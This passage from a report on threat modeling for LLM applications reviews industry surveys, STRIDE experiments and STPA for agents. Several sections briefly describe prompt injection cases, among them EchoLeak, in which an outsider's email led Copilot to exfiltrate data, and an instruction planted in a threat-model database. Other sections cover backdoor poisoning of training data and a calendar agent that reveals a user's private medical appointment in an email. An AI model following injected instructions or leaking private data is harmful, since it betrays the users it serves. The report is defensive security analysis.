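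ThreMoLIA's design retrieves from a database of earlier threat models, so an instruction planted in one project might affect later ones. The database is also worth stealing because it describes the weaknesses of many systems. The published tests of Auspex, ThreatModeling-LLM and ThreMoLIA don't include an attack of this kind.

The usual limits on an LLM application's permissions and retrieved text apply here too. Ordinary code can also compare the finished list with the team's own diagram, using STRIDE-per-element, and flag every element with no listed threats. This check would catch an instruction to ignore the payment component, but not one that made the model replace a serious threat with a trivial one.

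## Whether companies threat-model AI features before release

Hardly anyone has surveyed companies on whether they threat-model the AI features they release. ThreatModeler's survey was about using AI to write threat models. The closest figure comes from a May 2024 survey, in which 22% of respondents had adopted threat modeling specific to AI. Other surveys measure other things, such as whether a company has any security practices for AI, and their results range from 14% to 64%.

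### Interviews and surveys before ChatGPT

For a study published in 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations about attacks on machine learning. The organizations feared poisoning most, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022).

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews that came close to threat modeling sessions. Fifteen people at European start-ups each drew the pipeline of a real project and marked what could go wrong. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says they were held remotely because of COVID-19, so they must have happened later.

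The participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One thought membership inference would require logging in to the company's computer, although an attacker only has to query the model. Another thought poisoning would require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, although users upload the data. Someone who thinks this way would probably draw a trust boundary around the server and overlook attacks that arrive as normal input.

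Eleven of the 15 participants described their project as a series of steps, and six described several uses of machine learning in it, whereas most academic research examines one model by itself. The participants' view is closer to a data-flow diagram, but it didn't always help them find threats. When asked for a specific threat, one participant answered that threats were "everywhere".

Thirteen participants mentioned defenses, and all of them included ordinary ones such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. For example, some had people checking the data for purposes other than catching attackers.

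Grosse and colleagues then asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 17.3% said yes. But only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. Others described data breaches, botnets or stolen computing power. In the clearest case of poisoning, workers who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Labels were also the weak point in the TOREADOR case.

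About half the respondents thought an attack in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely. Most (82%) knew about machine learning, but only 29% knew about attacks on it. The questionnaire also included a made-up threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Some respondents reported high concern about it, although overall they rated it less relevant than the real attacks.

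### The access that attackers actually have

Academic papers on attacks also have threat models, which state what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 to find out how realistic these assumptions are (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They asked which parts of a system outsiders could access, then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attacks.

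| Attack | What the research usually assumes | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | Fewer than 11% took that share of their data from public sources, and 30% took none |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data and to the model's inputs | 4.7% gave outsiders both |
| Evasion, with the weights | Access to the weights and to the model's inputs | 4.1% gave outsiders both |
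| Evasion, without the weights | 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% set a limit in that range |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries | 12% set a limit in that range |

Query access tended to be all or nothing. Outsiders could make no queries to 36.5% of the systems and unlimited queries to about 16%, while many papers study attackers who can make a limited number of queries. Each type of attack was possible against some of the systems, but Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker.

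About 72% of respondents said outsiders couldn't access their training data, but at least 42% of that group took some of it from public sources, where a stranger may have altered it before the company collected it. Even a company that takes only 1% of its data from the web may still take in the roughly 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor.

The survey also provides little evidence about teams that only call someone else's model, because Grosse and colleagues didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. About half the respondents, though, fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained. The six attacks in the survey don't include prompt injection, which needs much less access than they do. The EchoLeak attacker, for example, needed only an employee's email address. The gap between academic and practical threat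 models is therefore probably smaller for an application that reads strangers' text than for the systems in this survey.

Respondents who knew more about AI security worked on systems that were no less accessible to outsiders. This is weak evidence about threat modeling, since a product may need to give outsiders access in order to work. But it suggests that knowing about the attacks isn't enough to change a design.

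### Current figures

The most encouraging result comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that the share of organizations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% of organizations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and about a third had no such process.

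For the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, interviewers telephoned 350 firms in January and February 2024. They asked the 239 firms that already used AI whether they had cyber security practices or processes "in place explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy". Of those 239 firms, 47% said no, 40% said yes, and 13% said they didn't know.

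A yes answer may be weak evidence that a firm threat-models its AI features. Of the 150 firms that had such practices or planned to, 29% didn't know what the practices were or would be, and 27% named firewalls. The published list of answers doesn't include threat modeling. The closest entry is a data protection risk assessment, which 5% mentioned.

DSIT's official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gives a more recent and lower figure. It covers 2,112 UK businesses, surveyed between August and December 2025. Of those using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

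Companies that sell AI security products have run their own surveys. Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* describes a survey in which SandboxAQ asked about full security assessments focused on AI. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) describes one in which HiddenLayer asked whether companies were planning and testing for attacks on their models.

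Only Lakera, a security vendor, seems to have asked directly about threat modeling for AI in a survey. It collected 1,000 responses in a week in May 2024, and 22% of respondents had adopted "AI-specific threat modeling" to prepare for threats to generative AI. A company could have adopted it for one product and skipped it for the next, so this figure doesn't show how many AI features get a threat model before release.

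| Survey | Who answered | What counts as a yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Organizations worldwide, some with over 100,000 employees | A process for assessing AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| DSIT, 2024 | 239 UK firms using AI | Security practices specifically for AI | 40% |
| SandboxAQ, via Help Net Security | 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU | A full security assessment focused on AI | 28% |
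| DSIT, 2025 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices to manage the risks of AI | 24% |
| Lakera, 2024 | 1,000 people, 60% with over five years in security | Threat modeling specific to AI | 22% |
| HiddenLayer, via BetaNews, 2024 | IT leaders | Planning and testing for attacks on models | 14% |

### Surveys of companies that already do threat modeling

Two other surveys asked about threat modeling in general. Threat Modeling Connect, a practitioners' community supported by a software vendor, gathered answers from more than 60 organizations for its *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*. Of these, 88% used STRIDE, usually combined with parts of at least three other methods. Most produced between 10 and 100 threat models a year, and 52% did not regularly report on them to management.

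Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* reports that 88% of respondents chose STRIDE as part of their company's strategy. This figure doesn't show how common threat modeling is, because the people who answer a threat modeling community's survey mostly work at organizations that already do it.

Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports a consultancy's survey of 130 people, mostly in the US, at companies with at least 500 developers. Only 45% said their company typically does threat modeling for every release, while the rest do it once a year or only for a product's first release. The share doing it for every release was 60% in financial services and 11% in the car industry. A company that doesn't do it for every release could easily add a chatbot to an existing product without threat-modeling it, yet still count as a company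 that does threat modeling.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from who answered. DSIT's 40% in 2024 and 24% in 2025 look like a sharp fall, but the first is a share of firms that already used AI, while the second also includes firms that were only adopting or considering it. In the later survey, 21% of all businesses had adopted AI and 31% were in the wider group. If every business with AI security practices had already adopted AI, the share among adopters would be

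24% × 31 / 21 ≈ 35%

which is fairly close to 40%. The 2024 survey also deliberately included more medium and large firms than a representative sample would, and DSIT warns against treating it as representative. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes the later one as a random sample. It includes many very small businesses, and only 30% of all the businesses had carried out any cyber security risk assessment in the past year. The figure for large businesses was 72%.

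The surveys also mix companies that buy AI with companies that build it. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 31% of firms that bought ready-made AI products had security practices for them, compared with 63% of those that paid someone to develop AI for them. The second group had only 35 firms, so the gap is uncertain. Firms that built their own AI were no more likely than average to have such practices, even though they have the most control over the design.

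Few buyers seem to check whether the vendor has dealt with security, though they may assume it has. When DSIT asked all 350 firms whether they expected any particular security features in AI companies' products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. In the later survey, only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers.

Finally, assessing a tool's security is much broader than threat modeling it. If the town council bought its pothole assistant from a vendor, a clerk who checked that the vendor had a security certificate could reasonably report that the council had assessed the tool. That check wouldn't reveal that a resident's text shares a context window with the neighbors' phone numbers. The World Economic Forum's 64% could include many checks of this kind. SandboxAQ, which used the stricter wording "full" assessment, found less than half that figure.

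The figures suggest that only a minority of companies threat-model their AI features. Lakera's 22% is probably too high for businesses in general, because most respondents were experienced in security. That figure is also more than two years old, and if threat modeling has grown as quickly as the assessments that the World Economic Forum measured, the share among large companies could now be much higher.

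### Why companies don't do it

None of these surveys reports why companies skip threat modeling for AI, but practitioners have explained why they don't worry about attacks on models, or why they have no security practices for AI. Those reasons probably apply to skipping threat modeling too.

Seven of the 15 people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed questioned whether anyone had the motive or the ability to attack them. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Of the 15, four said the problem was the responsibility of someone else, such as a client or another team, and nine believed they already had techniques that worked as defenses.

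In the 2022 survey, respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't access the data. That reasoning may be sound for a company that collects its own data, but it doesn't cover an application that retrieves emails from strangers. Respondents also said that the attack didn't matter for their application, or doubted that anyone would attempt it.

In DSIT's 2024 survey, the firms without AI security practices gave these reasons most often:

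| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| They hadn't considered it or didn't know enough | 14% |
| They didn't use AI for anything sensitive | 14% |
| They didn't use AI widely enough | 11% |
| Their general security practices already covered it | 10% |

The second reason can be a good one. A small utility company told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a very restricted chatbot on its website. If the chatbot can read only public pages and can't take any actions, the company might well conclude from a short threat model that the risk is acceptable. It would still need to check both conditions, and do so again when someone connects the chatbot to customer accounts.

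The last reason is partly right. Ordinary security work covers stolen passwords and exposed databases, but it misses threats that depend on how a model behaves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA and Google Cloud Study Finds Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor* similarly criticizes many organizations for treating AI security as an extension of their privacy work. In that survey, 52% of respondents named data exposure as their top concern and only 10% named data poisoning. Those priorities may be sensible for callers, though, since a successful prompt injection often exposes data.

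More recent surveys point to a lack of skills. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), based on 183 responses from June to August 2025, 39% named a shortage of skilled staff as a barrier to securing generative AI, up from about 25% a year earlier. In Wiz's *AI Security Readiness*, 31% of 100 respondents named a lack of AI security expertise as their main challenge, more than named any other. *Generative AI Remains Growing Concern for Organizations* (Sutherland, 2025) describes a survey by the testing company Cobalt in which 36% of security staff thought generative AI was moving faster than their teams could manage. All three companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when security teams appear overstretched. The skills shortage at least fits the request for training from the seven developers of the German email system.

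Threat modeling also takes time, although the published average may be too high. Security Compass puts it at just over 12 days, the total for five tasks such as drawing diagrams and holding meetings. Respondents could choose only "minutes", "hours", "days" or "weeks" for each task, and Security Compass counted each "weeks" answer as 15 days. Between 8% and 11% of respondents chose "weeks" for each task, and those answers account for more than half of the 12 days. The work probably takes most companies considerably less time. Only 8% said that security and compliance work was challenging because it took too much time, compared with 35% who had trouble staying up to date.

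It is harder to doubt that attackers target AI systems than it was in 2022. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 32% said their organization had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the past year. Those attacks didn't necessarily succeed, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.6% who described attacks on machine learning in 2022, because the respondents and questions were different. In Lakera's surveys, a smaller share reported security incidents involving generative AI, rising from about 9% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. Some of the respondents were players of Lakera's own game, Gandalf, and Lakera warns that its sample may lean toward people who already care about security.

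### Whether threat modeling reduces incidents

There seems to be no published evidence that companies that threat-model their AI features have fewer incidents. The closest figure is from Security Compass, which sells threat modeling software. It reports that threat modeling reduces risk in software generally by an average of 61.4%.

That number comes from respondents' estimates. The chart it seems to come from shows a reduction in the number of serious vulnerabilities per application, not a percentage, so it isn't clear what the respondents were estimating. Only 31% of the companies judged their threat modeling by whether incidents became less frequent. The most popular measure, at 50%, was whether the security team had become more efficient. The survey also had no comparison group of companies that don't do threat modeling.

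Comparing companies could wrongly suggest that defenses attract attacks, because an attack can prompt a company to add defenses. In the 2022 survey, practitioners who had seen someone circumvent their AI systems reported more defenses than those who hadn't. Similarly, in Lakera's 2025 survey, large enterprises reported both better preparation and more incidents. They may be more attractive targets, or better at noticing incidents.

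No one appears to have published a fairer test, in which some teams would threat-model their AI features before release, others would release similar features without doing so, and researchers would count the serious flaws found afterward.

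## Whether component-by-component analysis suits language models

Without such an experiment, the evidence on whether threat modeling suits language models has to come from worked cases and from older studies of ordinary software. Many of the cases used STRIDE-per-element or something close to it, which relies on four assumptions:

1. A component has a fixed function.
2. Trust belongs to a component, whatever text passes through it.
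3. An analyst can list threats one element at a time.
4. A mitigation closes a threat.

Microsoft, where STRIDE began, argued in February 2026 that generative AI breaks many assumptions of this kind. A model's output can vary even when the input doesn't. Models tend to follow instructions because developers optimize them to be helpful. Tools and memory let one failure spread to other components. Microsoft adds that many teams see AI systems fail in the gaps between components more often than at the obvious boundaries. Microsoft's shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, makes a similar claim, but neither document gives figures.

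Shostack and nccdavid see less need for change. Shostack considers ordinary data-flow diagrams sufficient for language models and MCP servers. nccdavid argued in 2024 that the risks match known ones once architects treat the model as untrusted, so reviewers can keep most of their methods. He expected hands-on testing to change more. He wanted testers to have the design documents and talk to the developers because models are slow and their answers vary.

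### What STRIDE misses in ordinary software

Analysts using STRIDE missed many threats long before anyone applied it to language models. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE to analyze a newspaper publishing system over three years. The third group's version already had login and access controls.

| Group | Precision | Recall |
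|---|---|---|
| First two years, 10 teams | 81% | 36% |
| Third year, 4 teams | 76% | 31% |

In the first two years, teams found an average of 21 valid threats and missed 39. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it applied to the system and was in Microsoft's published threat trees, which the students worked from, but wasn't in the team's report. Scandariato and colleagues suspect that the number of possible threats overwhelmed the students, since a diagram with about 14 elements had an average of 214. Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, and the students seemed unaware of how many they had missed.

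Professionals might well do better. But the researchers didn't count threats missing from the trees, so the true recall could be even lower.

The benefit of the diagram is also uncertain. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students to separate real threats from invented ones. The students considered data flow diagrams (DFDs) useful, but a DFD made no significant difference when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages. The experiment tested only whether students could judge a finished list, so a DFD may still help people find threats.

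In the trial on the German email system, the two best methods found only four of the nine applicable OWASP risks. Given the results above, low coverage on an AI product doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the OWASP risks are broad categories and the earlier results are for specific threats.

### Whether a model has a fixed function

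The database in the pothole system only stores reports unless someone tampers with it, whereas the language model's behavior depends on its input. The council might label the process "summarize report", but a resident's text could lead the model to write something different. STRIDE partly allows for this, because an analyst checks every process for all six classes of threat whatever its label, but the label can still limit which specific threats the analyst thinks of.

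If the analyst treats the model as an attacker, as nccdavid recommends, the model again has a fixed description, and the analyst doesn't need to predict its behavior.

Component-by-component analysis works well for limiting damage, but it doesn't show how well the model does its job. In the factory example, ordinary code can stop the machines if the model fails to. A model that keeps halting production for no reason is harder to handle, because overriding it could mean ignoring a real emergency. nccdavid suggests adjusting the model until it raises few enough false alarms, which requires someone to measure how it behaves.

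Those measurements may not apply everywhere. Microsoft points out that models perform differently across languages, dialects and cultures. If the council tested its model only on reports in English, it would know much less about how the model handles reports in Polish.

### Whether trust belongs to components

EchoLeak is the clearest case against assuming that data is safe because it comes from a trusted component. An outsider's email reached the model through trusted components, but its content was still untrusted. The healthcare analysis made this mistaken assumption when it treated flows inside a zone as secure. The model can't be relied on to tell trusted text from untrusted text, since the role-confusion experiments found that style can outweigh the tags that mark where text came from.

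Sion, Yskout and colleagues had already pointed out in *Security Threat Modeling* (2020) that data-flow diagrams don't show whether a program treats the data it receives as code. On their diagram of a hospital system, a database query looks like any other arrow. They also found that people use trust boundaries to mean at least three things: a change in privilege, an assumption about where the attacker is, or a group of machines on the same network. Two analysts could therefore draw the same boundary but mean different things by it.

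Beyer makes a related criticism of threat modeling for cloud-based organizations. Most methods assume that a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes. But in some of the most damaging recent incidents, the harmful action was authorized. In one, attackers tampered with an interface to trick someone with signing authority into approving a malicious transaction. The outsider's email similarly caused Copilot to misuse access it was authorized to have.

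An analyst can fix much of this by labeling each arrow with the least trusted party who could have written the text it carries. This takes no new symbols, as Shostack would expect. However, nearly every arrow after the model would then have the same label, so the team would still have to work out which flows matter most.

### Whether analysts can list threats one element at a time

Researchers tried analyzing more than one element at a time before language models were common. STRIDE-per-interaction examines a sender, a data flow and a receiver together. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested it against STRIDE-per-element, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students and a home monitoring system.

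Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or in valid threats found per hour. The 2018 experiment found a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure. Examining pairs of components is therefore not an obvious improvement, at least for students working on ordinary software.

Analyzing pairs may also miss an attack like EchoLeak, in which each step looks acceptable by itself. To find the attack, an analyst would have to follow the email's text from the mailbox to the outside server.

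The gaps in the email system trial are weaker evidence against working through a diagram, because the researchers analyzed only part of the system.

### Whether a mitigation closes a threat

Traditional threat modeling has always let teams accept a risk as an answer to Shostack's third question. Microsoft therefore overstates the contrast with AI threat modeling when it says the traditional kind assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely. But ordinary software does have complete fixes for some flaws, such as SQL injection, and no known defense against prompt injection is as complete. Shostack agrees that the problems seem inherent to language models and that the best defenses are probabilistic.

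A team can make this manageable by recording the model's mistake and its consequence as separate threats. For example, "The model follows an instruction in a customer's email" has to stay open, but "The model shows one customer another customer's records" can be closed if the backend attaches the customer's identity to every request.

Microsoft similarly advises designers to limit the damage a misled model can do. It expects some risk to remain in these systems, so it also recommends logs that connect each action to the prompt, tool or data source behind it.

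### One failure in a million

The size of the residual risk depends on how often people use the product:

expected failures per day = uses per day × probability of failure per use

For a global assistant with a billion uses a day and a one-in-a-million failure, that is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 failures a day

The same failure rate means something very different for smaller products:

| Product | Uses per day | Expected failures |
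|---|---|---|
| Council's pothole assistant | 50 | One in about 55 years |
| A company's support chatbot | 100,000 | One every 10 days |
| Global assistant | 1 billion | 1,000 a day |

Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for products used on a massive scale. On a typical five-point scale, a rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as a constant but trivial nuisance. A team might then postpone work on the catastrophe, even though with so many users it will happen every day.

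Microsoft's alternative is to set priority by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. If the assistant revealed someone's medical records, that failure would be a high priority for all three products. The company can rely on staff to investigate each case if the failure is rare, but it needs automatic controls if the failure is frequent. If each of the global assistant's 1,000 daily failures took 15 minutes to investigate, the company would need 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 people on eight-hour shifts.

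The mistake is to rate likelihood per use when the harm depends on the total number of failures, and to squeeze that number into a scale from 1 to 5. Multiplication still works if a team uses the expected failures per year and the harm from each one, and the result would show that the global assistant has a serious problem.

The one-in-a-million failure rate is also an average over ordinary use. An attacker who finds an input that triggers the failure can use it repeatedly, so the average is a poor guide to how often deliberate attacks will succeed.

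Evidence from ordinary software gives some support for putting impact first. Tuma's *Finding security threats that matter* compared STRIDE, in two industrial case studies, with a variant that concentrates on the critical parts of a system. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but found twice as many high-priority threats with the variant. For an agent that can read email and make payments, though, many threats could rank at the top on impact alone, and the team would need some estimate of likelihood to choose between them.

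### STPA, which starts from unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA is based on the premise that most accidents in complex software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. This premise distinguishes STPA from failure mode and effects analysis, which Mauri and Damiani borrowed for STRIDE-AI.

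STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause each one.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Here they are applied to the pothole agent's command to send a repair crew:

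| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent dismisses a report of a dangerous hole as a duplicate |
| Provided when it shouldn't be | The agent sends a crew to a street with no hole |
| Too early or too late | The crew arrives before anyone has closed the lane to traffic |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent cancels the job halfway through because a new report calls the hole fixed |

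The analyst doesn't have to know at first whether the cause is a prompt injection, a hallucination or an out-of-date record. A rule against sending a crew before the lane is closed protects the workers in all three cases.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked correctly.

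The researchers started with what the user and the other attendees value, such as privacy and prompt notice of changes, and turned these values into rules. An email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, and each attendee must receive one email after every change to an event. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones automatically and asking the user about the rest.

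Doshi and colleagues checked this design in Alloy, a tool that searches a simplified model of a system for rule violations up to a set number of steps. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They hadn't yet built the enforcement software, and the guarantee depends on correct labels, so the rule won't protect the appointment's title unless something marks it as private.

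Other applications cover the people and software around the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists' changes to a system's language models as a control action. A DFD of the running product would probably leave these changes out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis. Some of the hazards it found fit STRIDE, such as an unlogged model call (repudiation) or an altered description that steers the analysis (tampering). Another hazard, that the tool emails a report before its errors are resolved, is a timing problem with no obvious STRIDE class.

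STPA also produces long lists. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios.

No published study seems to compare STPA and STRIDE on an LLM system. The closest is *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019), in which Torkildson, Li and Johnsen studied a three-meter model of an autonomous ship that they had already analyzed with STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Adding a data-flow diagram revealed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components, while adding an attack tree revealed one.

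Torkildson and colleagues explain that STPA-Sec can overlook data flows that don't affect how the ship is controlled, so it can miss leaks. That would be a serious gap for an assistant like Copilot, because an analyst might not think of displaying an image as a control action. When the researchers did the data-flow analysis first and then continued with STPA, they found more connections that needed encryption. They always combined the two methods, though, so the study doesn't show what a data-flow analysis would miss by itself.

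### Where the sides really differ

| Case | Assumption that failed | What could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed OpenAI agents | The package service only downloads software | Asking what an attacker in the sandbox could do with the service |
| Healthcare assistant | Text inside a trusted zone is safe | Following an outside article through the orchestrator |
| EchoLeak | Text that trusted components pass along is safe | Comparing who can write to the context window with who may read what is in it |
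| Calendar agent | Tools that are safe separately are safe together | Starting from what the user could lose |
| TOREADOR | Signed data is protected from tampering | Noticing that Light-source adds the labels after signing |

None of these cases needs a new diagram symbol, which supports Shostack. Most of them involve familiar security problems, as nccdavid would expect. But an analyst who checked one element at a time could easily miss all five, which supports Microsoft's point about gaps. These positions are compatible, because a team can keep the same diagram and read it differently.

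The disagreement is about whether a team can plan for the worst case and ignore how the model usually behaves. nccdavid's approach is strongest when ordinary code can enforce a limit, as with the financial records that a backend refuses to release. Variation in the model's behavior matters little there, because the backend withholds the records whatever the model outputs.

Component-by-component analysis is much weaker when the harm comes from the answer itself. Ordinary code generally can't check whether a medical assistant has recommended the right drug, or whether a chatbot has correctly identified a ship's cargo. For those products, a team needs Microsoft's approach of estimating the range of likely behavior, including rare failures, and then deciding whether the product is acceptable at all.

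The table also benefits from hindsight, since EchoLeak's route is easy to find on a diagram after someone has described the attack. The students who analyzed the newspaper system had reference material that listed the threats they missed, so a team may not notice a problem even when its diagram contains the necessary information.
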